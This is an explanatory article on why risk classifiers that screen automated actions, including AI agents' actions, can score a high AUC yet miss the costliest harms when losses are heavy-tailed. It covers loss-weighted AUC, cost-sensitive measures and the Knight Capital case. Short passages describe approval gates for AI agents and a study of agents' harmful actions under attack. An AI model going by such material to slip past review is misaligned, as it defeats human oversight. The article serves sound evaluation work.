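# Why a risk classifier with a high AUC can still miss the costliest automated actions

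## Risk scores, AUC and heavy-tailed losses: the background

A risk classifier estimates how likely an automated action is to be harmful before the action runs. An action is harmful here if running it would cause a loss. The classifier gives each proposed action a number, called a risk score, and a higher score means the action is more likely to be harmful. Banks score card payments this way, and software companies now do the same for the actions of AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and move money with little supervision.

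Developers usually summarize how well risk scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones with a single number, the AUC, which ignores the size of each loss. This matters little if all harmful actions cost about the same, but often they do not. In some fields, a tiny share of events accounts for nearly a third or more of all the money lost, and a classifier with an excellent AUC can miss those events. Understanding how this happens requires some terms from classifier evaluation and a little of the mathematics of large losses.

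### From proposed action to review

When an automated system proposes an action, such as a transfer of $4,000 to a new supplier, the classifier gives it a risk score. The action runs if the score is below a threshold the operator has chosen. Otherwise, the classifier has flagged the action, and the system either blocks it or holds it for review by a person or a slower system.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" for AI agents. Deny rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules then pass low-risk actions, and the rest go to a human. The framework sorts actions by reversibility (whether anyone can undo them) and impact (how much damage a mistake would do). A risk score that expresses only the probability of harm leaves out impact.

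Sending every action to a human would not solve the problem, because people who face too many prompts start to click "approve" by reflex, which Huang and Zhou call approval fatigue. Reviewers also cost money. An operator therefore has a review budget, the number or share of actions that people can review, and must set the threshold so that the flagged actions stay within that budget.

### Measuring a classifier

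Take 1,000 proposed actions, 10 of them harmful. The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is 1%. Suppose that the classifier flags 50 actions, and that 8 of those are harmful. A table of this kind is a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 42 | 948 | 990 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Harmful actions are the "positive" class, so the 8 are true positives and the 42 are false positives. Count recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful actions that the classifier flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags (42 of 990, or about 4.2%). Accuracy is the share of all actions on the correct side of the threshold (956 of 1,000, or 95.6%). Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful (8 of 50, or 16%). More than four out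 of five reviews therefore find nothing harmful, which an operator who knows only the recall and false-positive rate may not expect.

The confusion matrix counts actions but leaves out their costs. Suppose nine of the ten harmful actions would cost $1,000 each and the tenth $91,000, for a total of $100,000. Loss recall is the share of that total that lies in the flagged actions. The classifier flags eight of the ten harmful actions, and the confusion matrix is the same whichever eight they are, but loss recall depends on whether they include the $91,000 action. If the classifier misses that action, the eight flagged ones account for $8,000 and loss recall is 8%. If it catches that action, they account for $98,000 and loss recall is 98%.

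A confusion matrix shows a classifier's results at one threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add flagged actions, of either kind, so neither count recall nor the false-positive rate can fall. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots count recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The threshold in the table gives one point on the curve, with a false-positive rate of 4.2% and count recall of 80%.

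AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If two harmful actions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, there are six pairs to compare. The action at 0.9 scores above all three harmless ones, which counts as 3. The action at 0.4 scores below one, ties with another and scores above the third, which counts as 1.5. The AUC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

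AUC depends only on the order of the scores. When the scores are meant to be probabilities, they can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely they match observed frequencies. A classifier that assigns a 2% probability of harm to each of 1,000 actions is well calibrated at that level if about 20 of them prove harmful. Dividing all its probabilities by ten would not change the AUC, but it would ruin the calibration, because actions scored at 0.2% would still prove harmful about 2% of the time.

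Tail calibration is calibration for extreme outcomes, covering both how often they occur and how large they are. A model that predicts one loss above $1 million every twenty months has poor tail calibration if such losses occur every four months, even if its probabilities for ordinary actions are right.

### Heavy-tailed losses

A loss distribution is heavy-tailed when a small share of events holds a large share of the total. The standard mathematical model is the Pareto distribution, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. It has a minimum loss m and an exponent α, the tail index. The probability that a loss L exceeds some amount x is

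P(L > x) = (m/x)^α, for x of at least m.

Doubling the amount cuts the number of losses above it to a quarter when the tail index α is 2, but only to about 44% when α is 1.2. The smaller α is, the more slowly losses become rarer as they get larger, and the more of the total comes from large losses.

The mean loss is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1. If α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite, and the average of the recorded losses keeps climbing, in jumps, as larger events come in. The variance is finite only if α is above 2.

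For α above 1, a short derivation gives the share of the total loss that the costliest events hold. Let f be the top fraction of events, for instance 1%. The smallest loss in that group is the amount x that a fraction f of losses exceed, so (m/x)^α = f, and x = m·f^(−1/α). The Pareto distribution has the convenient property that losses above any amount x again follow a Pareto distribution with the same α and with x as the new minimum, so their mean is αx/(α − 1). The top group contributes f times that mean. Dividing by the overall mean αm/(α − 1) leaves f·x/m, which is

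share of total loss held by the top fraction f = f^(1−1/α).

| Top fraction of events | α = 2 | α = 1.5 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 46% | 68% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 32% |

If all events caused the same loss, the top 1% would account for 1% of the total loss. Under an exponential distribution, a common model with a light tail, they would account for between 5% and 6%. The shares in the table are for the distribution as a whole. Shares in individual batches of events will vary around these values, and will vary widely when α is close to 1.

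### Evidence from cyber and bank losses

Real losses rarely follow a Pareto distribution across their whole range, so analysts usually fit it only to losses above some threshold. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019), for example, separates "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks". The tail index describes the extreme losses.

In an early study, *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) analysed 956 incidents in which organisations lost control of personal records such as credit card numbers. The incidents occurred between 2000 and November 2008, mostly in the United States. Above about 70,000 records per incident, the sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The number of incidents per month changed enormously over the period, but the mix of large and small incidents did not. Because the exponent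 is below 1, the cumulative number of records lost depends on the few largest incidents. The study measured losses in records rather than money, and the cost per record varies.

Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, also estimated the index for financial losses, using two commercial databases. Advisen had 5,789 cyber incidents of known financial cost, and SAS OpRisk covers publicly reported operational losses above $100,000 (losses from failed processes, systems and people, or from outside events such as fraud). Their preferred estimates for malicious cyber incidents were 0.90 in Advisen and 0.97 in SAS. For incidents due to negligence, they were 0.64 and 1.15, and for non-cyber operational losses, 1.05 and 1.11. Record counts had a heavier tail than financial losses, consistent with Maillart and Sornette's lower figure.

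The point estimates put the index for monetary losses below 1, but both that and the distance from 1 are uncertain. The Advisen estimate for malicious incidents is based on the 87 largest losses, and its 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 1.17. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reports a finite mean loss, which would put the index above 1. The data may also be biased, because Advisen has a known financial cost for only a small minority of its incidents, and a database of public reports may over-represent disasters. Eling and colleagues compared incidents before and after US states made data breach notification compulsory and found no clear sign of such a bias, but their test covers only incidents involving personal data. The index seems to be around 1, though it could be well above or below that.

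Bank losses show a similar pattern. According to Garzon Rozo, Crook and Moreira (2017), in *Modelling Operational Risk using Extreme Value and Skew t copulas*, Moscadelli (2004) and de Fontnouvelle and colleagues (2006) both found roughly Pareto-type tails in operational losses. Moscadelli's data, in *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, covered more than 47,000 losses at 89 banks.

The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) describes a later and much larger collection, which allows a check without statistical fitting. It covers 10.6 million losses from 119 banks, totaling €59.6 billion. The 20 largest losses made up 29.5% of that total. Losses of €20,000 or more made up 1.6% of the count and 90% of the total. Putting these two pairs of numbers into the top-share formula and solving for α gives about 1.10 and 1.03. Pooled data from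 119 banks will not follow a single Pareto curve exactly, so these values match the estimates of Eling and colleagues only roughly, but they come from a different source and a different method. The data also end before the worst of the financial crisis.

These figures describe incidents at firms, which are larger units than single automated actions. They make it plausible that losses from automated actions are heavy-tailed, but they don't measure those losses.

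### Knight Capital, 2012

A single software fault can cause a loss at the far end of a heavy-tailed distribution. Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its automated order router lost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

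In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function, out of use since 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched the old function on, so orders carrying the flag restarted it on the eighth server. The function had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counting elsewhere in 2005 and had not retested what remained, so the server now sent orders without stopping. The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million executions in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes.

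Several of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached the router, but none compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to anything that could stop the trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the disabled function. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

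One disaster cannot establish a tail index, but this case shows how much the loss per action depends on what counts as an action. Spread evenly, the loss is about $115 per execution, which is unremarkable, or about $2.2 million per customer order. The same morning's losses would therefore have a very different distribution for a classifier that scores individual executions than for one that scores customer orders.

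### A worked example

In a hypothetical company, automated systems propose 1,000,000 actions a month, including payments, refunds and changes to its servers.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actions per month | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful actions per month | 1,000 (base rate 0.1%) |
| Loss from a harmful action | Pareto, minimum $1,000, α = 1.2 |
| Mean loss per harmful action | $6,000 |
| Expected loss per month without review | $6 million |
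| Cost of one review | $20 |
| Review budget per month | about 10,000 reviews ($200,000) |

For simplicity, we assume that a review always recognises and stops a harmful action. The tail index of 1.2 is fairly mild because it is slightly above every point estimate for monetary losses in Eling and colleagues' comparison. A value below 1 would be easy to defend on their evidence, but the mean loss would then be infinite and a monthly expected loss would be meaningless.

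Harmful actions cost $6,000 on average, but half cost less than about $1,800 and only about 12% cost more than the mean. The costliest 1%, ten actions in an average month, each cost more than about $46,000. In the long run they account for 46% of all losses, or roughly $2.8 million a month. A loss above $1 million occurs about once every four months. Monthly losses therefore vary widely, and a quarter with low losses is weak evidence that the system is safe.

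Reviewing every action would cost $20 million a month to prevent $6 million in losses. Reviewing actions at random would also lose money, because each review costs $20 and the expected loss from an average action is $6. The company must therefore choose which 1% of its actions to review. Its budget covers 10,000 reviews, and 1,000 actions are harmful, so if a classifier ranked every harmful action above every harmless one, all the harmful actions would be reviewed. An imperfect classifier leaves some harmful actions outside the top 10,000, and the company's losses depend on which ones.

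## How AUC and accuracy count errors

In the worked example, about ten harmful actions a month cause nearly half of the company's losses. A classifier that misses those ten could still have a high AUC, depending on how much each harmful action contributes to the score. AUC is calculated by comparing harmful and harmless actions in pairs, so we can find each harmful action's contribution by grouping together the pairs that include it.

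### AUC as an average of placements

Take n harmful actions and m harmless ones. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write AUC as a sum over all n × m pairs, each with the same weight. Now collect the pairs that involve one particular harmful action, number i. The share of harmless actions that it outranks, with ties counting half, is its placement, p_i. Every harmful action appears in exactly m pairs, so AUC is the plain average of the placements:

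AUC = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) / n.

In the earlier example with an AUC of 0.75, the two harmful actions have placements of 1 and 0.5.

If an operator sets the threshold just low enough to flag action i, its placement p_i is the share of harmless actions that run without review. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, accordingly describes AUC as an average over thresholds. It is the average share of harmless actions that run without review if every level of count recall is equally likely, and the average count recall if every false-positive rate is equally likely.

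Hand gives a further version for screening. If the operator is equally likely to review any share of all actions, from none to every one, the average count recall is

π/2 + (1 − π) · AUC,

where π is the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1% this is almost exactly the AUC. An AUC of 0.95 therefore means that count recall averages about 95% over all conceivable review budgets, nearly all of them larger than the 1% of actions that the company can afford to review.

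AUC gives each of the n harmful actions a weight of 1/n, whatever it costs. A $1,000 refund and a $1 million transfer contribute equally to AUC if the classifier ranks them above the same share of harmless actions.

### How much loss a high AUC can leave out

Suppose that a fraction f of the harmful actions rank below every harmless action, and that the other harmful actions rank above every harmless one. The first group has a placement of 0 and the rest have a placement of 1, so

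AUC = f · 0 + (1 − f) · 1 = 1 − f.

This is a lower bound on AUC for any classifier that ranks the remaining harmful actions perfectly. If the misplaced actions outranked even a few harmless ones, their placements would be above 0 and AUC would be higher. Misplacing a fraction f of the harmful actions therefore lowers AUC by at most f, no matter which actions they are.

AUC is 0.99 whether the classifier ranks the costliest or the cheapest 10 of 1,000 harmful actions last, but the company's losses differ greatly. About 46% of the expected loss gets through in the first case, while the company loses about $10,000 in the second. The table extends the comparison to other values of f, using the Pareto distribution from the worked example.

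| Harmful actions ranked last | AUC | Expected monthly loss let through if they are the costliest | Expected monthly loss let through if they are the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | $1.9 million (32%) | $1,000 |
| 1% | 0.99 | $2.8 million (46%) | $10,000 |
| 5% | 0.95 | $3.6 million (61%) | $51,000 |
| 10% | 0.90 | $4.1 million (68%) | $104,000 |

Many developers would be pleased with an AUC of 0.95, but on these assumptions, using a classifier with that score could mean losing 61% of the money or less than 1% of it.

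Suppose the company wanted an AUC high enough to guarantee, on its own, that the actions ranked last account for no more than 10% of the expected loss. With a tail index of 1.2, f would have to be one in a million, which allows one misplaced action every 83 years at 1,000 harmful actions a month. No test set could confirm such an AUC, so AUC alone cannot give the company a useful guarantee in this example.

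Even this understates the problem, because a harmful action can escape review without ranking last. If reviewers can check only the top 1% of actions, a harmful action runs unchecked when 2% of the harmless actions rank above it.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is even less informative. If the company's classifier flags nothing, it classifies 999,000 of the 1,000,000 actions correctly, so its accuracy is 99.9% even though it lets through the full $6 million.

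A classifier that ranks every harmful action above every harmless one is less accurate than one that flags nothing if the company uses its whole review budget. It flags 10,000 actions, of which 1,000 are harmful and 9,000 are harmless, so its accuracy is 99.1%, which is 0.8 percentage points lower than if it flagged nothing. The company spends $200,000 on these reviews and prevents all $6 million of losses.

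As Flores and colleagues point out, accuracy implicitly treats a false positive and a false negative as equally costly. For the company, a miss costs on average 300 times as much as an unnecessary review. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, describe a similar problem in card fraud, where there are roughly 1,000 legitimate transactions for every fraudulent one. A false alarm may cost little more than a phone call, while a missed fraud can cost thousands of dollars. If both errors counted the same, there would be little to lose by classifying every transaction as legitimate.

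Each action, harmful or not, counts for one millionth of the company's accuracy. At a fixed threshold, failing to flag the ten costliest harmful actions lowers accuracy by 0.00001. The same ten actions can lower AUC by 0.01, a thousand times as much, because AUC averages over the harmful actions alone.

One remedy is to price the two kinds of error separately. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, define a weighted accuracy:

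weighted accuracy = (w · TP + (1 − w) · TN) / (w · P + (1 − w) · N).

Weighted accuracy is (w·TP + (1 − w)·TN) / (w·P + (1 − w)·N), where TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and true negatives, and P and N are the numbers of positive and negative cases. The weight w is the cost of a false negative divided by the combined cost of a false negative and a false positive. In an example with 100 cases, 20 are positive and a false negative costs nine times as much as a false positive. A classifier that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 80%, while one that finds 15 of the 20 positives but raises 30 false alarms has an accuracy of 65%. Weighted accuracy reverses the order, with about 31% for the first and 71% for the second.

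Lombardo and colleagues prove that weighted accuracy ranks classifiers in order of their total cost if every false negative costs the same and every false positive costs the same. When costs vary, weighted accuracy still multiplies the number of missed actions by an average cost. For the company, it would count any ten missed actions as 10 × $6,000, or $60,000, even if they were the ten that cost $2.8 million.

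### Weighting each harmful action by its loss

A measure of ranking that counts dollars instead of actions needs only a change of weights. Let L_i be the loss from harmful action i. In loss-weighted AUC, the weight of an action is its share of the total loss:

loss-weighted AUC = (L_1·p_1 + L_2·p_2 + … + L_n·p_n) / (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_n).

Loss-weighted AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a harmful action above a random harmless one when harmful actions are drawn with probability proportional to their loss. An action that loses $91,000 is then 91 times as likely to be drawn as one that loses $1,000.

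Loss-weighted AUC is also the average of loss recall over all false-positive rates, just as ordinary AUC is the average of count recall. A classifier flags a harmful action with placement p at every false-positive rate above 1 − p, which is a share p of all possible rates, so the loss from that action gets a weight of p in the average, as it does in loss-weighted AUC. The corresponding curve plots loss recall, instead of count recall, against the false-positive rate. *ROC graphs with instance-varying costs* (Fawcett, 2006) adapted ROC graphs to costs that vary from case to case, which critics had said the graphs could not handle.

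The difference between the two versions of AUC has a simple form. Write L̄ for the mean loss of a harmful action. The covariance of loss and placement is the mean of their products minus the product of their means, and the mean placement is AUC:

cov(L, p) = (L_1·p_1 + … + L_n·p_n)/n − L̄ · AUC.

Dividing by L̄ turns the first term on the right into loss-weighted AUC. Rearranging gives

loss-weighted AUC = AUC + cov(L, p) / L̄.

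The covariance is zero if all harmful actions cost the same or, apart from chance variation, if costly ones are neither easier nor harder to detect than the others. In both cases AUC fairly summarizes how well the classifier ranks the losses, even if the losses are heavy-tailed. AUC becomes misleading when costly actions have lower placements than other harmful actions, for instance because the classifier has seldom seen actions of their kind.

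Heavy tails do determine how much a given relation matters. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so the correction term can be written as

correlation × (standard deviation of placement) × (standard deviation of loss / mean loss).

When losses are nearly equal, the last factor is small, so even a strong correlation has little effect on the result. With heavy-tailed losses, the factor can be large enough for a seemingly negligible correlation to produce a wide gap between AUC and loss-weighted AUC. In the worked example, ranking the 1% with the largest losses last gives an AUC of 0.99 but a loss-weighted AUC of only 0.54.

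The two measures can rank classifiers in opposite order, as an example with five harmful actions shows. Four of the actions would cost 1 each, and the fifth would cost 96. Classifier A ranks the four low-cost actions above every harmless action, but it ranks the high-cost one above only half of the harmless actions. Classifier B ranks the high-cost action above every harmless action and each low-cost one above 70% of them.

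| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Placement of the four small actions | 1 | 0.7 |
| Placement of the large action | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Covariance divided by mean loss | −0.38 | +0.228 |
| Loss-weighted AUC | 0.52 | 0.988 |
| Count recall with no false positives | 80% | 20% |
| Loss recall with no false positives | 4% | 96% |

Classifier A has an AUC of (4 × 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.90 and a loss-weighted AUC of (4 × 1 + 96 × 0.5)/100 = 0.52. Classifier B has an AUC of (4 × 0.7 + 1)/5 = 0.76 and a loss-weighted AUC of (4 × 0.7 + 96 × 1)/100 = 0.988. A developer who compared the classifiers by AUC would choose A, and count recall with no false positives would seem to confirm the choice. But the operator would have to flag half of all harmless actions to catch the large action with A.

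Like AUC, loss-weighted AUC averages over false-positive rates too high for any operator to accept. It also requires an estimate of the loss each harmful action in the test data would have caused, and when losses are heavy-tailed, a single action can decide the result. In the five-action case, the ranking of one action determines 96% of the measure.

### The dispute over AUC and the cost ratio

The best-known criticism of AUC concerns a different aspect of costs, namely how the cost of missing a harmful action compares with the cost of flagging a harmless one.

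Let a missed harmful action cost c_H and a false alarm cost c_F. At any threshold, the expected cost per action is

c_H · π · (1 − count recall) + c_F · (1 − π) · (false-positive rate).

The threshold that minimises this sum depends only on the ratio of the two costs. In the simplest case, it is the score at which the probability of harm equals c_F / (c_H + c_F). If a false alarm costs $20 and a miss costs $6,000, that probability is about 0.33%.

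Operators often don't know the ratio in advance. Hand's approach is to average the minimum cost over a range of plausible ratios, each with a weight for how likely it is. He then shows that AUC amounts to such an average, for one peculiar choice of weights. If the optimal thresholds have the same distribution as the scores of all actions, harmful and harmless together, and the two costs sum to 1, the average minimum cost is

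2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

Every classifier has its own distribution of scores, and each threshold corresponds to a cost ratio, so each classifier has its own implied distribution of cost ratios. In one of Hand's examples, two ROC curves both have an AUC of 0.75, but the implied probability that the two errors are equally serious is about 0.7 for one curve and zero for the other. The seriousness of a missed fraud cannot depend on which software the bank uses to look for it. Hand concludes that AUC is "fundamentally incoherent" as a measure of misclassification cost, and likens it to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres and comparing the numbers.

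His alternative, the H-measure, has the same distribution of cost ratios for every classifier. Let c be one error's share of the combined cost, c_H / (c_H + c_F). Hand recommends that researchers choose a distribution for c from their knowledge of the problem, and that they also report a standard version with the Beta(2,2) distribution, whose density is 6c(1 − c). This has its peak at equal costs and falls to zero at the extremes. The H-measure is then

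H = 1 − (average minimum cost) / (average minimum cost of a useless classifier),

so that 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

Hand compared AUC and H on a small set of bank customers. A model using personal details such as age and number of children had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. A second model, using housing costs and other outgoings, had a higher AUC (0.591) but a lower H (0.035). The two measures can therefore rank models differently on real data. But both models were close to useless, and a gap of 0.003 in H is too small to show much about which was better.

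Hand and Anagnostopoulos proposed a new default because of their experience with very unbalanced data. One researcher who wrote to them had data in which the smaller class made up 0.032%, so treating both errors alike made little sense. The new distribution peaks where the cost ratio is the inverse of the class ratio. For the company, which has 999 harmless actions for every harmful one, it peaks where a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm. But the distribution is so wide that only about 0.7% of it lies at or above the company's actual cost ratio of 300 to 1, compared with about 0.003% under Beta(2,2). An operator with even a rough idea of the costs would do better to follow Hand's first recommendation and choose a distribution that matches them.

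Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's derivation but reject the assumption that the operator always finds the best threshold for the cost ratio. They argue that the operator may not know how to find it, and that the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data.

They therefore separate the threshold from the costs. The cost share c is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the threshold is the score of an action drawn at random from the data. Averaging over c gives both errors the same weight, which leaves the ordinary error rate at each threshold. Averaging that over the random thresholds gives, with costs scaled so that they sum to 2,

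expected cost = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + (π² + (1 − π)²)/2.

AUC is now a linear function of expected cost under the same assumptions for every classifier, so the objection that it is incoherent no longer applies. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011), by the same three researchers, develops the idea further and links several common measures to expected loss through different rules for setting the threshold.

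Flach and colleagues also show that H is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve. A cost curve plots a classifier's lowest achievable cost against a quantity that combines the cost ratio and the class ratio. They consider Beta(2,2) no less arbitrary than a uniform distribution. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) also calls Hand's distributional assumptions arbitrary, but finds AUC of limited value for evaluating classifiers. Hand had conceded that his default was partly arbitrary, but considered this much less harmful than a standard that changes with the classifier. The two mathematical results are compatible, and *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) reports both.

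AUC can be coherent without being a good guide to the company's costs. A threshold set at the score of a random action flags half of all actions on average, which for the company would mean 500,000 reviews a month instead of 10,000. At a base rate of 0.1%, raising AUC from 0.5 to 1 lowers the expected cost in the formula only from 0.500 to 0.499, because nearly all of the cost comes from the random thresholds. Flach and colleagues also give a version that combines the class ratio and the cost ratio into a single, uniformly distributed quantity. The expected cost is then (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4, so AUC has a substantial effect at any base rate, but the thresholds are still random.

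Accuracy weights all errors equally, but AUC does not, despite a common claim that it does. AUC gives equal weight to every pair of one harmful and one harmless action, so all harmful actions count equally, as do all harmless ones. It doesn't fix how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm, which is why Hand could derive one relative weight from it and Flach and colleagues another.

The classifier with the higher AUC can be the wrong choice even when the classes are balanced and the two kinds of error are about equally serious. A related rule of thumb treats AUC as safe under those conditions, and Ratigan and Cowen (2025) write in *The VOROS* that choosing the classifier with the higher AUC then makes perfect sense. Suppose one classifier ranks 60% of harmful actions above all harmless ones and scatters the rest at random among the harmless ones, for an AUC of 0.80. Another ranks 55%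 of harmful actions above everything else and mixes the remaining 45% at random with the highest-scoring 45% of harmless ones, for an AUC of 0.90. With balanced classes and equally serious errors, the first is the better choice because its lowest achievable error rate is 20%, compared with 22.5% for the second.

None of this work deals with losses that differ among harmful actions. Hand assigns one cost to each class. Flach and colleagues explicitly assume the same, that the cost "does not depend on the example but only on its class". Ratigan and Cowen propose a new measure, the volume over a three-dimensional ROC surface, that can handle a range of possible cost ratios but still uses one cost for all false negatives.

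At a base rate of 50% and with the Beta(2,2) distribution, H is about 0.72 for classifier A and 0.58 for classifier B, the same order as AUC. A different base rate or cost distribution could reverse that order, but not because of the loss of 96. If that loss belonged to one of the other four harmful actions, the ROC curves would be unchanged, and so would AUC, H, the area under the cost curve and Ratigan and Cowen's volume. An operator who accepts Hand's criticism and switches to the H-measure could therefore still choose the classifier that misses 96% of the losses.

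### A test with long-tailed costs

Whether averages are good enough in practice depends on how unequal the costs are, and Lombardo and colleagues tested this by simulation. They begin with an identity. If each missed positive has its own cost, the total cost of a classifier's errors is

(average cost of a miss × number of misses) + (average cost of a false alarm × number of false alarms) + deviations,

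where the deviations are the differences between the actual costs of the misclassified cases and the averages. Measures based on a confusion matrix can take account of the first two terms at most. They work if the deviations roughly cancel out. When the company's classifier misses the ten costliest actions, the first term is $60,000 and the deviations come to about $2.7 million.

The simulation concerned customer churn, where a company tries to predict which customers will leave so that it can offer them an incentive to stay. A false alarm costs the company the price of the offer, while a miss costs it the revenue that the offer might have saved, which varies by customer. Each simulated dataset had 200 customers, with revenues drawn from a public dataset of telephone customers' monthly charges.

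Lombardo and colleagues varied the share of customers who leave and the ratio of the two error costs over a grid. At each point of the grid they did the following:

1. They chose at random which customers would leave, and repeated this to obtain 100 samples.
2. For each sample they generated 201 sets of predictions, one for every possible number of predicted leavers from 0 to 200, and picked the predicted leavers at random.
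3. They ranked the 201 sets by total cost and by weighted accuracy, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical.
4. They averaged the correlations over the 100 samples.

With ordinary customers, weighted accuracy followed total cost closely over almost the whole grid, even though costs varied considerably. The standard deviation of the cost of a miss was typically about 0.8 times its mean, and many times the mean at some points of the grid. A second simulation, of credit scoring, gave similar results.

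They then added a group of very large customers to the churn data, varying its share from 1% to 20% of customers and from 20% to 99% of revenue. Weighted accuracy stopped tracking total cost reliably when roughly 2% or fewer of the customers held 60% or more of the revenue. It still tracked cost fairly well if the large customers held 40% or less of the revenue, or if they made up at least 5% of all customers.

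These limits show roughly where averages become unsafe. With a tail index of 1.2, as in the worked example, the costliest 2% of harmful actions hold about 52% of the expected loss, which is between the two regions. With an index of 1.1, they hold about 70%, which is inside the region where weighted accuracy failed. The bank losses that the Basel Committee collected are further inside that region, with 1.6% of the losses making up 90% of the total. The comparison is loose because the simulated data had two distinct groups of customers instead of a continuous tail, and 2% of 200 customers is only four people.

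The test was also easy in some respects. The 201 sets of predictions ranged from flagging nobody to flagging everybody, and much of the difference in cost between them came from the number flagged, which weighted accuracy captures. Choosing between two competent classifiers that flag the same number of actions is harder, because which actions they miss then matters more. The simulation's "ROC-AUC" measure averages count recall and the share of negatives correctly left unflagged at a single threshold, so the simulation did not test AUC over a full curve.

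The simulation's most important limit is that its predictions were random. A large customer was as likely to be missed as a small one, so the covariance of loss and placement was zero apart from chance. The failures that Lombardo and colleagues found therefore came from bad luck with a few large customers. A trained classifier can do worse if it systematically gives costly actions lower scores than cheap ones. Averages could then mislead even where they were adequate in the simulation.

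## Why the costliest actions can receive low scores

A classifier with a high AUC can rank the costliest actions low, but a high AUC does not cause this. As the covariance term showed, AUC misleads only when costly harmful actions have lower placements than less costly ones. This might happen because of how developers label the data and train the classifier, what information the classifier receives, and how often severe cases occur. There is also good evidence of the opposite pattern, in which most errors fall on cases of little importance.

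### Labels without severity

Developers usually train a classifier on past actions that people have labelled harmful or harmless. These labels don't record the size of the loss, so the classifier learns to estimate only the probability of harm. A costly action can therefore get a low score even if that estimate is accurate.

Suppose one type of refund at the company is wrong 10% of the time, at a cost of $1,000 per error, and its database migrations fail 0.5% of the time, at a cost of $1 million per failure. A perfectly calibrated classifier scores the refunds at 0.10 and the migrations at 0.005. If reviewers only have time for the refunds, each review prevents an expected loss of $100, while each unreviewed migration has an expected loss of $5,000.

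Yes/no outcomes cause a similar problem when developers compare safeguards. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) graded what AI agents did under attack on a seven-level scale. The level depends on whether anyone can undo the action, whether it affects other people and whether it gives someone new access. The top level is for a chain of increasingly harmful actions. One safeguard cut the share of successful attacks on the language model GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes at the two highest levels rose from one to three. With about 50 episodes in each condition, that rise could easily be chance. But a success rate would not show such a rise at any sample size, because it counts every successful attack equally, however harmful.

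### Training that counts cases equally

Most classifiers learn by minimising a quantity called cross-entropy. If q_i is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of action i, then

cross-entropy = −(ln q_1 + ln q_2 + … + ln q_N).

In machine learning, the "loss" that a classifier is trained to minimize is not a financial loss. Each action contributes one term to it, whether the action would cost $1,000 or $1 million.

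Suppose the classifier gives a 1% probability of harm to the ten most costly of the 1,000 harmful actions in an average month, and 50% to the other 990. Raising the probability for the ten to 90% would lower the cross-entropy by 10 × ln(0.90/0.01), or 45. Raising it for the 990 to 55% would lower the cross-entropy by 990 × ln(0.55/0.50), or 94. If the classifier cannot do both, training leads it to make the small improvement on the 990, even though the ten account for nearly half of the expected loss.

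The obvious remedy is to multiply each term by the cost of the action. Researchers have tried this with mixed results, discussed below.

### Few severe examples

Of the roughly 12,000 harmful actions that the company's systems propose in a year, only about three cost more than $1 million. Those three might be a payment to the wrong account, a deleted database and a faulty change to a server, which have little in common that a classifier could learn. The next such loss may be of a new kind. For instance, a classifier trained on Knight Capital's earlier incidents would probably have had no example of a retired function restarting on one of eight servers.

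Severe cases are rare in logs, but developers can collect or write more of them for the training data. *BingoGuard* (2025), a study of models that detect harmful text, compares detection at four levels of severity. Detection generally, but not always, improved as severity rose. The study tentatively attributes this to the training data of one widely used model, WildGuard, which came mostly from the two highest levels. If that is right, a classifier does best at the severity levels that were common in its training data, so one trained on a company's own logs, where low-severity cases are common, would do best on those cases.

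### Facts the classifier does not receive

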